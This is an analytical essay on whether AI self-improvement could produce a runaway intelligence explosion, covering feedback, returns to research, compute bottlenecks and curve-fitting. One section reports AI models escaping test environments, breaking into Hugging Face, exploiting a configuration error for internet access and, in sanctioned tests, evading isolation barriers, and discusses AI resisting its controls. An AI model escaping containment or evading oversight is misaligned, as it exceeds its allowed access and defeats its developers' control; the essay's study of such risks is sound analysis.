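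In a nuclear bomb, the negative feedback comes from the explosion. Yudkowsky gives a neutron multiplication factor of around 2.3. At that rate, one neutron can lead to the fission of a kilogram of uranium in about 67 generations, which take less than a microsecond. The energy blows the core apart, neutrons escape, and the factor drops below 1. In the Hiroshima bomb, less than 2 per cent of the uranium had split by then. The breakdown ended the growth without any oscillation first, but the reaction had already released enough energy to destroy the city.

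The bomb also shows the weakness of a broader argument from history. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that the Earth still exists in its current form, so every runaway process in its history has met a limit. But we can't infer from this how far the next process will go before it meets one. The sample is also biased, because nobody would be alive to observe a process that had destroyed the planet.

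Yudkowsky himself uses the comparison to describe speed. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can quickly reinvest its gains, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He contrasts this with an "intelligence combustion", in which the world economy as a whole still does most of the work on AI, so growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. In the terms of the previous section, an AI is prompt critical if the fast loops alone have a reproduction number above 1.

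He says he is not arguing by analogy, and he gives a good reason for caution. Fermi calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, but nobody has a theory that could predict the equivalent threshold for AI research.

### Overshoot and collapse

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of the world economy by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model in which population and industry grow past what the planet can support and then collapse. According to their 2004 update, a system overshoots if it is growing fast, there is a limit it cannot safely pass, and the signals or responses that should slow it arrive late. The delayed logistic equation meets all three conditions, but N returns to K because overshooting leaves K unchanged. For a collapse, the overshoot must also damage whatever sets the limit.

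Suppose a pasture can feed 1,000 sheep and the flock overshoots to 1,280. If the grass recovers, the flock settles back to around 1,000. But if the extra sheep strip the soil so that the pasture can feed only 600, the flock is more than twice the new limit, and it does further damage while it shrinks.

Anyone who predicts that an AI boom will end in collapse, rather than a slowdown, has to say what the boom would destroy. Running out of easy improvements destroys nothing, because AI systems keep the abilities they already have. A boom might, however, destroy the trust of investors or the public. If a serious accident led people to withdraw money, electricity or legal permission, AI research could fall below the level it would have sustained with slower growth.

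### Oscillations before a singularity

Some researchers have claimed that oscillation does give advance warning of a singularity. Johansen and Sornette, who fitted hyperbolas to world population in 2001, also studied curves that oscillate faster and faster as the date approaches. A simple version adds a wave to the curve of 1960:

N = K/(t0 - t)^k × [1 + b cos(ω log(t0 - t) + φ)]

The wave depends on the logarithm of the time left until t0, so the time left shrinks by the same factor from each peak to the next. If the factor is 2, the peaks might come 40, 20, 10 and 5 years before t0. The researchers saw such patterns in stock markets before crashes and in long-run economic data. They estimated that the accelerating growth of population and output would end in 2052, give or take ten years.

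If the pattern is real, we can calculate the singularity's date from the peaks. Peaks in 1960, 1980 and 1990 point to a singularity in 2000. But the result is very sensitive to errors in dating the peaks. If the middle peak came in 1978, the intervals are 18 and 12 years instead of 20 and 10, and the singularity moves to 2014. Population and output figures are rarely accurate enough to date a gentle peak to within two years.

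The extra wave also raises the number of fitted quantities from three to six, which makes a good match by chance more likely. David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano showed in 2013 that curves of this family are inherently hard to fit, because very different values can match the data almost equally well. The date of the singularity was among the least certain values. They concluded that the published margins of error for such dates were probably too narrow.

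The mechanism is also a problem, because late negative feedback with a fixed delay produces swings of roughly constant length, about four delays each near the threshold. Shortening swings would require either a delay that shrank as growth sped up or some other process. A run of shortening oscillations in AI progress would therefore be weak evidence for a singularity date. The absence of oscillation would not be reassuring either, since a simple positive feedback loop runs away without oscillating.

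### Late responses to AI

Company pauses, public reaction and law act on AI only after its capability has risen. Company pauses have been the quickest of the three. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most capable models from working in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored that work case by case. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

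By 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research jobs involving Astra or hacking remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

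A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October.

These pauses count as negative feedback because rising capability helped to cause them. They also came within days or weeks of the events that triggered them. But a temporary pause mostly shifts the growth curve later. If research had stopped completely for those 11 days and then continued as before, AI would have reached each later level 11 days late. The real delay was probably shorter, since the pause did not cover all research and other companies carried on. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that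 "neither is stopping", referring to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Repeated pauses would do more. If every doubling of capability triggered an 11-day pause, no doubling could take less than 11 days, and Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. But capability could still double 33 times a year, an eight-billion-fold increase. To restrain growth seriously, the pauses would have to get longer or more frequent as growth sped up.

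OpenAI's lasting changes may matter more than the pauses. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If, as an extreme case, this applied to all of its research computing and the budget were fixed, the research would get 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the computing it had before. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, progress would then be about 10 per cent slower at every level of A, because k would be lower and r unchanged.

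Reviews can also lengthen the generation time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company accepts that its new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. The review before staff use matters more for the self-improvement loop, because a model can help with most of the company's work only after passing it.

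Law and politics have been slower. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that political pressure lay behind OpenAI's agreements that month to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. Even if the lawsuit had changed the company's behaviour on the day it was filed, feedback delayed by four months could hold a process steady only if deviations took more than 2.8 months to double. Court cases and new laws normally take much longer than four months to have an effect.

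### Where the engineering comparison fails

A thermostat has a set point, the temperature it maintains, and the population servo would have needed one too. Nobody has agreed on a level or growth rate of AI capability to maintain. OpenAI says it aims to keep its ability to understand, align and secure its models ahead of what they can do, but neither quantity has an accepted unit. OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents and test results, which show that something has gone wrong or might soon, but don't measure how far capability is from a target.

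The thresholds for oscillation also assume that g, c and T stay constant or change slowly compared with the disturbance. Burtsev makes the same assumption when he derives his reproduction number. In an accelerating system g rises, perhaps quickly, but the delay T can also shrink, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and its monitoring system is already meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If T fell in proportion as g rose, gT would stay the same and faster growth would be no harder to stabilise. This seems more plausible for automated monitoring than for courts and legislatures.

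The parts of an engineered system do not usually work against its controls. Yudkowsky notes that when an operator inserts a control rod into a pile of uranium, the bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out". An AI system might resist its controls if getting around them served its goals. The Tribune reports that in OpenAI's own tests before training resumed in October, teams of AI agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI had asked them to try, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The ability to find such weaknesses can strengthen the negative feedback or defeat it, depending on whether the developers or an uncontrolled system find them first.

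## Estimating the negative feedback on AI research

Internal limits slow AI research, as do outside constraints such as pauses, lawsuits and safety rules. Easy ideas run out, experiments need chips, researchers duplicate one another's work, and data centres take years to build. Whether any of these limits would prevent self-sustaining acceleration depends on its strength, and economists have measured some much better than others.

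### Diminishing returns

The usual measure of diminishing returns is the return to research, which is λ/β in Jones's equation. As before, λ is the response of progress to more research labour, and β is the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of technology in that equation is δL^λ A^(-β). It stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so under steady growth

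λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L)

Economists can therefore estimate the return from two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research labour. Progress therefore accelerates if the return is above 1, which is the earlier condition that λ > β.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) applied this measure to the US economy, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives a return of 0.27. Bloom et al.'s central estimate was about 0.32. At a return of 0.32, research effort must rise almost ninefold each time productivity doubles to keep productivity growing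 at a steady rate.

Returns to research can differ greatly between technologies. The same method gives a return of about 5 for the chip figures behind Thorstad's objection to Bostrom, because capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

Bloom's economy-wide figure also assumes that research effort drove productivity growth, which the data barely support. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about as much information for telling λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ was zero, in which case extra researchers had no effect on productivity. Anyone who accepts Bloom's figure therefore needs some other reason to believe the assumption.

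For software, the same paper gives these returns:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (central estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data because programmers have updated the Stockfish engine frequently since 2013 and tested its strength as they went. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research group where all three authors worked, describes such detailed records as the exception. At a return of 0.83, each doubling of efficiency requires about 2.3 times as much research labour to keep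 up the pace, but automated research would supply only twice as much.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew on several fields of computing and concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But they measured effort by the number of human researchers. If computing power for experiments also contributed to the improvement, and it grew faster than the number of researchers, then effort grew faster than they assumed and the true return is lower than they estimated.

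Estimates of returns that include computing power as an input still fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs at the leading AI companies, staff and computing combined, roughly triple each year. The estimates they collect for annual growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Those rates give returns from 0.4 to 2.1. The estimate for the initial training of the largest models, 2.5-fold, gives 0.8. Ho and Whitfill also found estimates on both sides of 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but they call the available measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect.

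Bloom's low figure for the whole economy is therefore weak evidence against acceleration in software. The software estimates slightly favor a return above 1, but many are so close to 1 that a modest error in either growth rate could reverse the conclusion.

### Experimental computing power

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. Better software increases the number of AI systems doing research without increasing the number of chips.

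Whether software can accelerate on its own then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to staff by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs into effective research effort, F:

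F = (γK^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-γ)L^((σ-1)/σ))^(σ/(σ-1))

K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and γ sets how much computing power matters. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1-γ). In the table, K stays at 1, γ is 1/2, and only L increases.

| σ | F when L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
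| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 |

Extra thinking can substitute for experiments if σ is 2, perhaps because researchers design them better or choose them more carefully. If σ is 0.5, having a million times as many researchers only doubles the research effort, because there aren't enough chips to run their experiments.

Putting F in place of L in Jones's equation gives the conditions for an explosion from software alone:

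- **σ above 1.** λ must be larger than β, as before.
- **σ equal to 1.** (1 - γ)λ must be larger than β. With γ at 1/2, λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it is not.
- **σ below 1.** β must be below zero, so ideas would have to get easier to find. A fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Progress can still accelerate temporarily when σ is below 1. In the first row of the table, a one per cent rise in L raises F by K/(K + L) per cent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the total elasticity stays above 1 until L reaches a fifth of K. Progress at a company with many chips and few researchers could therefore accelerate until a shortage of chips stopped the acceleration.

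To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and the computing power of training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and got opposite answers.

The first version counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research budgets. Companies would do this if computing power could replace staff, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

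The second version counts experiments close to the size of each company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still took a shrinking share of the budget, which in this version suggests that the companies could not replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ is -0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

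Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The second version has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Once the second version controls for training computing, research computing has no independent variation left, and the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. The assumed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and with data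 this poor, forecasts should not rely heavily on either value of σ.

The best reply to the bottleneck is Forethought's argument that better algorithms make experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument does not depend on σ. But if each experiment has to resemble the best current model, and developers use the same algorithms to build a better one, the size of a useful experiment grows as fast as the efficiency. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes this.

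The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this as fixed. If AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, the number of useful experiments could keep rising without new chips.

A shortage of training compute could also cap the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect.

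They also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for different algorithms, and the ceiling might be higher than the historical record suggests.

### Limits on parallel research

Besides arguing that some steps in research have to follow others, Trammell argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at once, because they have to divide up the problem, avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together. He gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of technology that raises this limit.

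His three cases (the usual explosion, a later one and exponential growth) depend on how fast the limit rises. To put them into Jones's equation, suppose that the largest usable amount of research labour rises as A^p. While the limit applies, the exponent on A is

r = 1 + pλ - β

Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, and start with A = 1 and k = 1.

- **p of 1 or more.** The limit keeps up with the supply of AI researchers. The exponent is 1.1, and the singularity comes at t = 10, as it would without the limit.
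- **p between 0.83 and 1.** With p at 0.9, the exponent is 1.04 and the singularity comes at t = 25.
- **p of 0.83.** The exponent is 1, so growth is exponential.

If p is lower still, growth is slower than exponential. A small change in p can therefore greatly delay the singularity or prevent it.

Nobody has measured p, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, probably because of duplicated work. Those studies are evidence about λ for human research, where Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the limit on using them. They provide little evidence about the effect of a sudden millionfold increase in research effort.

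AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and experimental records, and begin work without years of training. Presumably, they also would not leave to found competing companies. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. In the equation, this raises the limit but leaves p unchanged, so it can make a singularity happen sooner but cannot cause one that would not otherwise occur.

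Identical copies also have identical blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, since they can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain.

The limit on numbers would matter less if researchers were more capable. Tadepalli points out that a model that counts only the quantity of research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. If he is right, a loop that only adds copies of the same AI is weaker than the standard model implies, and sustained acceleration depends more on making each copy better.

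### Construction and power

A company that runs short of chips can try to buy more, but larger orders take longer to fill. Using mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale, from planning a project to using the result.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
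| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The power estimates are somewhat optimistic. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI assumes that demand from AI will remove some of the obstacles that slowed their construction.

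Lead times matter partly because investors are likely to fund a thousandfold expansion in tenfold steps, checking whether the AI from each step earns money before paying for the next. If each step takes longer, investors find this out later and spending grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in mid-2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

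Suppose the first tenfold expansion of computing power takes three years and each later one takes a year longer than the last. A thousandfold expansion then takes 12 years instead of 9, and a millionfold expansion takes 33 instead of 18. This growth is slower than exponential, and by Ord's theorem it cannot have a singularity, because infinitely many expansions would take infinite time. The software loop could still accelerate on existing chips.

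The figure of a year per tenfold increase is rough. Another passage in the same analysis implies eight months and gives four months as plausible. Determined companies can also build faster than is typical. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies could also save time by applying for permits before they have funding, and robots and AI-designed projects might shorten construction further.

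The expected slowdown was not obvious in later figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. The estimate measures computing power rather than dollars and covers the whole industry, so it doesn't directly test the forecast for OpenAI.

Construction also provokes opposition, a negative feedback that Epoch AI's lead times do not include. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

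### Uneven progress

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others, which can turn an acceleration into a temporary growth spurt. In the example that Cunningham and colleagues give, training a model needs two processes whose costs add:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, so 1/A1 and 1/A2 are the resources each needs per unit of output, and 1/A is the total. AI improves only the second process.

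Suppose the first process uses 1 unit of resources and the second uses 9, for a total of 10. If AI cuts what the second process uses by a factor of ten, the total falls to 1.9 and overall efficiency rises 5.3-fold. If AI cuts it by a factor of a hundred, the total falls to 1.09 and efficiency rises 9.2-fold. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, however good AI becomes at the second process.

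The feedback weakens as the second process improves. At first, that process accounts for nine-tenths of the cost, so a one per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by 0.9 per cent. After a hundredfold improvement, it accounts for only 8 per cent of the cost, so the next one per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.08 per cent.

A process can also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where it can check results using few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where testing takes many resources. They cite no measurements of how the gains divide among these tasks.

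Models' abilities can also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve rapidly at optimising code but much more slowly at work that needs judgement, or at tasks for which developers have little data.

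In their model, broad capability accelerates only if the total elasticity of software improvement stays above 1 after adjusting for how well software gains carry over to broad capability. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1. If every 1 per cent rise in software efficiency makes the carry-over 0.2 per cent weaker, the adjusted figure is 0.9. Software then accelerates, but the growth of broad capability slows.

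Both kinds of unevenness could disappear. AI might start to improve the process that was holding the others back, restarting the acceleration. A narrow system might also discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with broad tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues model growth spurts but have no data on when the spurts end, so they can explain why an early acceleration might stop but can't predict how large it would be.

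### Economic loops that relieve bottlenecks

Many of these obstacles look permanent only because the models hold computing power fixed. More capable AI can raise output and revenue, and companies can spend that revenue on more chips, data and research. If σ is below 1, any given number of chips still limits what research effort can achieve, but the limit rises as companies add chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combine these economic loops with technological loops between fields of research. Their condition for acceleration uses a table, or matrix, in which each number shows how strongly one growing quantity speeds up another. Here is a made-up example with two quantities, software efficiency and computing power:

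| | Software efficiency rises 1% | Computing power rises 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Speed of growth in computing power | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If A is software efficiency and T is computing power, the equations are

dA/dt = A^0.8 T^0.3 and dT/dt = A^0.3 T^0.8

Software (A) and computing power both start at 1. If computing power stays fixed, software grows as A = (1 + t/5)^5. It reaches 243 at t = 10, but its percentage growth rate falls throughout. Computing power grows in the same way if software stays fixed, so neither loop's percentage growth rate can rise without the other.

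When both quantities grow, they stay equal because swapping A and T turns each equation into the other. Replacing T with A in the first equation gives dA/dt = A^1.1, which has a singularity at t = 10.

The number 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of changes without altering their proportions, and the dominant one is the largest. Here the mix is an equal rise in both quantities, and if each rises by one per cent, both speeds rise by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent. When more than one quantity accumulates, the dominant eigenvalue replaces the total elasticity as the number that must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

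The links between the quantities need not be equally strong. Suppose computing power speeds up software by 0.9 per cent instead of 0.3, while software speeds up the growth of computing power by 0.1 per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is still 1.1, but software now rises three per cent for every one per cent rise in computing power. Two quantities that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together only if the product of the two links exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. In both examples the links multiply to 0.09 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both links were 0.1, their product would be 0.01, the dominant eigenvalue would be 0.9, and growth would slow.

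In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, Davidson and colleagues express the same condition in dollars. Growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

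That is the strongest answer to a bottleneck argument that treats chips as fixed. But the six years depend on elasticities that nobody has measured well, and Cunningham and colleagues count five more that their own model requires once it includes economic loops. One is how strongly AI capability raises output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

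The loop is easier to see inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors have paid for more of their expansion than customers have. The link from AI capability to computing power therefore depends on investors' expectations, and could weaken suddenly even if the technology kept improving.

The eigenvalue condition for accelerating growth assumes that each quantity responds immediately, but Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. An explosion within six years would leave time for only one round of factory building, so it would have to come mainly from software and more productive use of existing factories.

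The table below compares the sources of negative feedback. "Removes" means the feedback would prevent a singularity under the stated condition, even if growth accelerated for a time.

| Source | Form of negative feedback | Effect on a singularity | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas getting harder to find | Diminishing returns | Removes it if β is at least as large as λ; otherwise delays it | Several estimates, but most ranges for software include a return of 1 |
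| Computing power for experiments | Ceiling on research effort | Removes it for software alone if σ is below 1 and ideas do not get easier to find; more chips raise the ceiling | Poorly; the same 27 observations give 2.58 and -0.10 |
| Computing power for training | Ceiling on capability | Removes it if better algorithms always need larger training runs | Evidence that past progress favoured large runs, but the reason is unclear |
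| Limits on parallel research | Speed limit that better technology can raise | Delays it if the limit rises fast enough; otherwise removes it | Not measured |
| Construction and power | Speed limit that tightens with scale | Removes it from loops that need new hardware, unless lead times shrink towards zero; leaves the software loop alone | Good records of past projects, but only a rough estimate of how lead times grow |
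| Uneven progress | Ceiling set by the part that AI does not improve | Removes it unless AI starts to improve that part too | Models and examples, with no estimate of when a growth spurt would end |

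## Choosing evidence that separates the models

Economists have measured the separate sources of negative feedback too poorly to show whether AI research can accelerate by itself. Another approach is to examine which growth model the record of AI progress follows. Fitting curves to that record may not distinguish the models, because models that predict very different futures can fit the same past almost equally well.

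### Why a good fit proves little

The hyperbola A = 1/(1 - t/10), with t in years, becomes infinite at year 10. The table compares it with two curves that have no singularity. One is an exponential that matches the hyperbola at years 0 and 3. The other is a super-exponential that matches it at years 0, 3 and 5, with a growth rate that starts at 8.9 per cent a year and rises by about 2 percentage points each year.

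| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Steadily rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 2.59 | 3.84 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.92 | 4.97 |
| 10 | infinite | 3.28 | 6.55 |

The hyperbola and the exponential differ by less than 2 per cent between years 0 and 3, by about 10 per cent at year 5, and by nearly a factor of two at year 8. The population estimates of 1960 scattered by about 7 per cent around their curve. With that much scatter, a single measurement could not separate the hyperbola and the exponential before about year 5. The third curve is harder to rule out because it stays within 1 per cent of the hyperbola for the first five years.

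A curve that closely fitted data on AI progress has already proved misleading. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the last released in November 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. An S-curve like this is halfway to its ceiling at the midpoint, which implied that the horizon would never more than double from its level that June. The horizon soon passed that limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reproduces METR's plot up to May 2026, and the horizon is still rising exponentially.

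The comparison of errors favoured the S-curve because that curve has three adjustable values and the exponential has two. The comparison also fitted the curves by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts for far more than getting a one-minute horizon wrong by a factor of two.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either curve, but their argument for expecting a slowdown does not depend on the failed fit. AI capability may be the product of several technologies, such as larger models and training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The product can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving, but it levels off after the last one. Smooth exponential growth so far is therefore weak evidence that the next technology will arrive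 soon enough to continue it.

### What a limited range can show

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity, because a singularity depends on the whole curve. He still counts a total elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it.

His example is a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t^2), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Under the power law, by contrast, a rising growth rate would imply a singularity.

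The reciprocal of the growth rate also helps to tell this curve from a hyperbola. For a hyperbola, as with the population curve, the reciprocal falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. In Ord's example the reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3 months. A straight line through the first two would reach zero in the third month, but the second drop is smaller than the first.

The elasticity also differs between the two curves. On a hyperbola it stays at r. For e^(0.05t^2) it is 1 + 1/(2 log(A)), which falls from 1.5 when A has grown 2.7-fold to 1.07 when A has grown a thousandfold. An elasticity that is above 1 but falling is therefore much weaker evidence for a singularity than one that holds steady. Ord's objection applies to both calculations, since the trend could change outside the measured range, but each can rule out a particular hyperbola.

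### How the choice of measure misleads

Chess programs have improved linearly in rating but exponentially in their odds of winning. Super-exponential growth can likewise appear or disappear when a modeller switches between a measure and its logarithm, but a singularity remains in both.

Whether a singularity appears can depend on the measure used. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. On average it completes 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine years and infinitely many after ten. Divided by 10, these figures give the hyperbola in the table above. Yet the system's accuracy has only risen steadily to 100 per cent, with no feedback. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

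METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capability in human terms. The measure does that well but shares some of this weakness. A system that could reliably complete any task of the kinds in METR's test, however long, would have an infinite horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job and might be no faster at improving AI.

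METR (2026) sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so that horizons must eventually grow super-exponentially. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* gives that argument and a second one, that the gap in difficulty between tasks is much larger among short tasks than among long ones. Neither argument requires AI to do any AI research. We should therefore expect horizon growth to accelerate with or without a self-improvement loop, so acceleration alone cannot show that the loop exists.

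Forecasts that extrapolate the horizon depend heavily on how super-exponential its growth is. One widely used forecasting model has a parameter for the difficulty of each doubling of the horizon relative to the one before. A value of 1 makes every doubling equally hard, while 0.92 makes each 8 per cent easier than the last. At 0.92 and a constant pace of research, infinitely many doublings would take 12.5 times as long as the first. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing the parameter from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR says there is little data on what the value should be.

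The horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time people needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the flat stretch would look like a burst of acceleration. They do not dispute the overall exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

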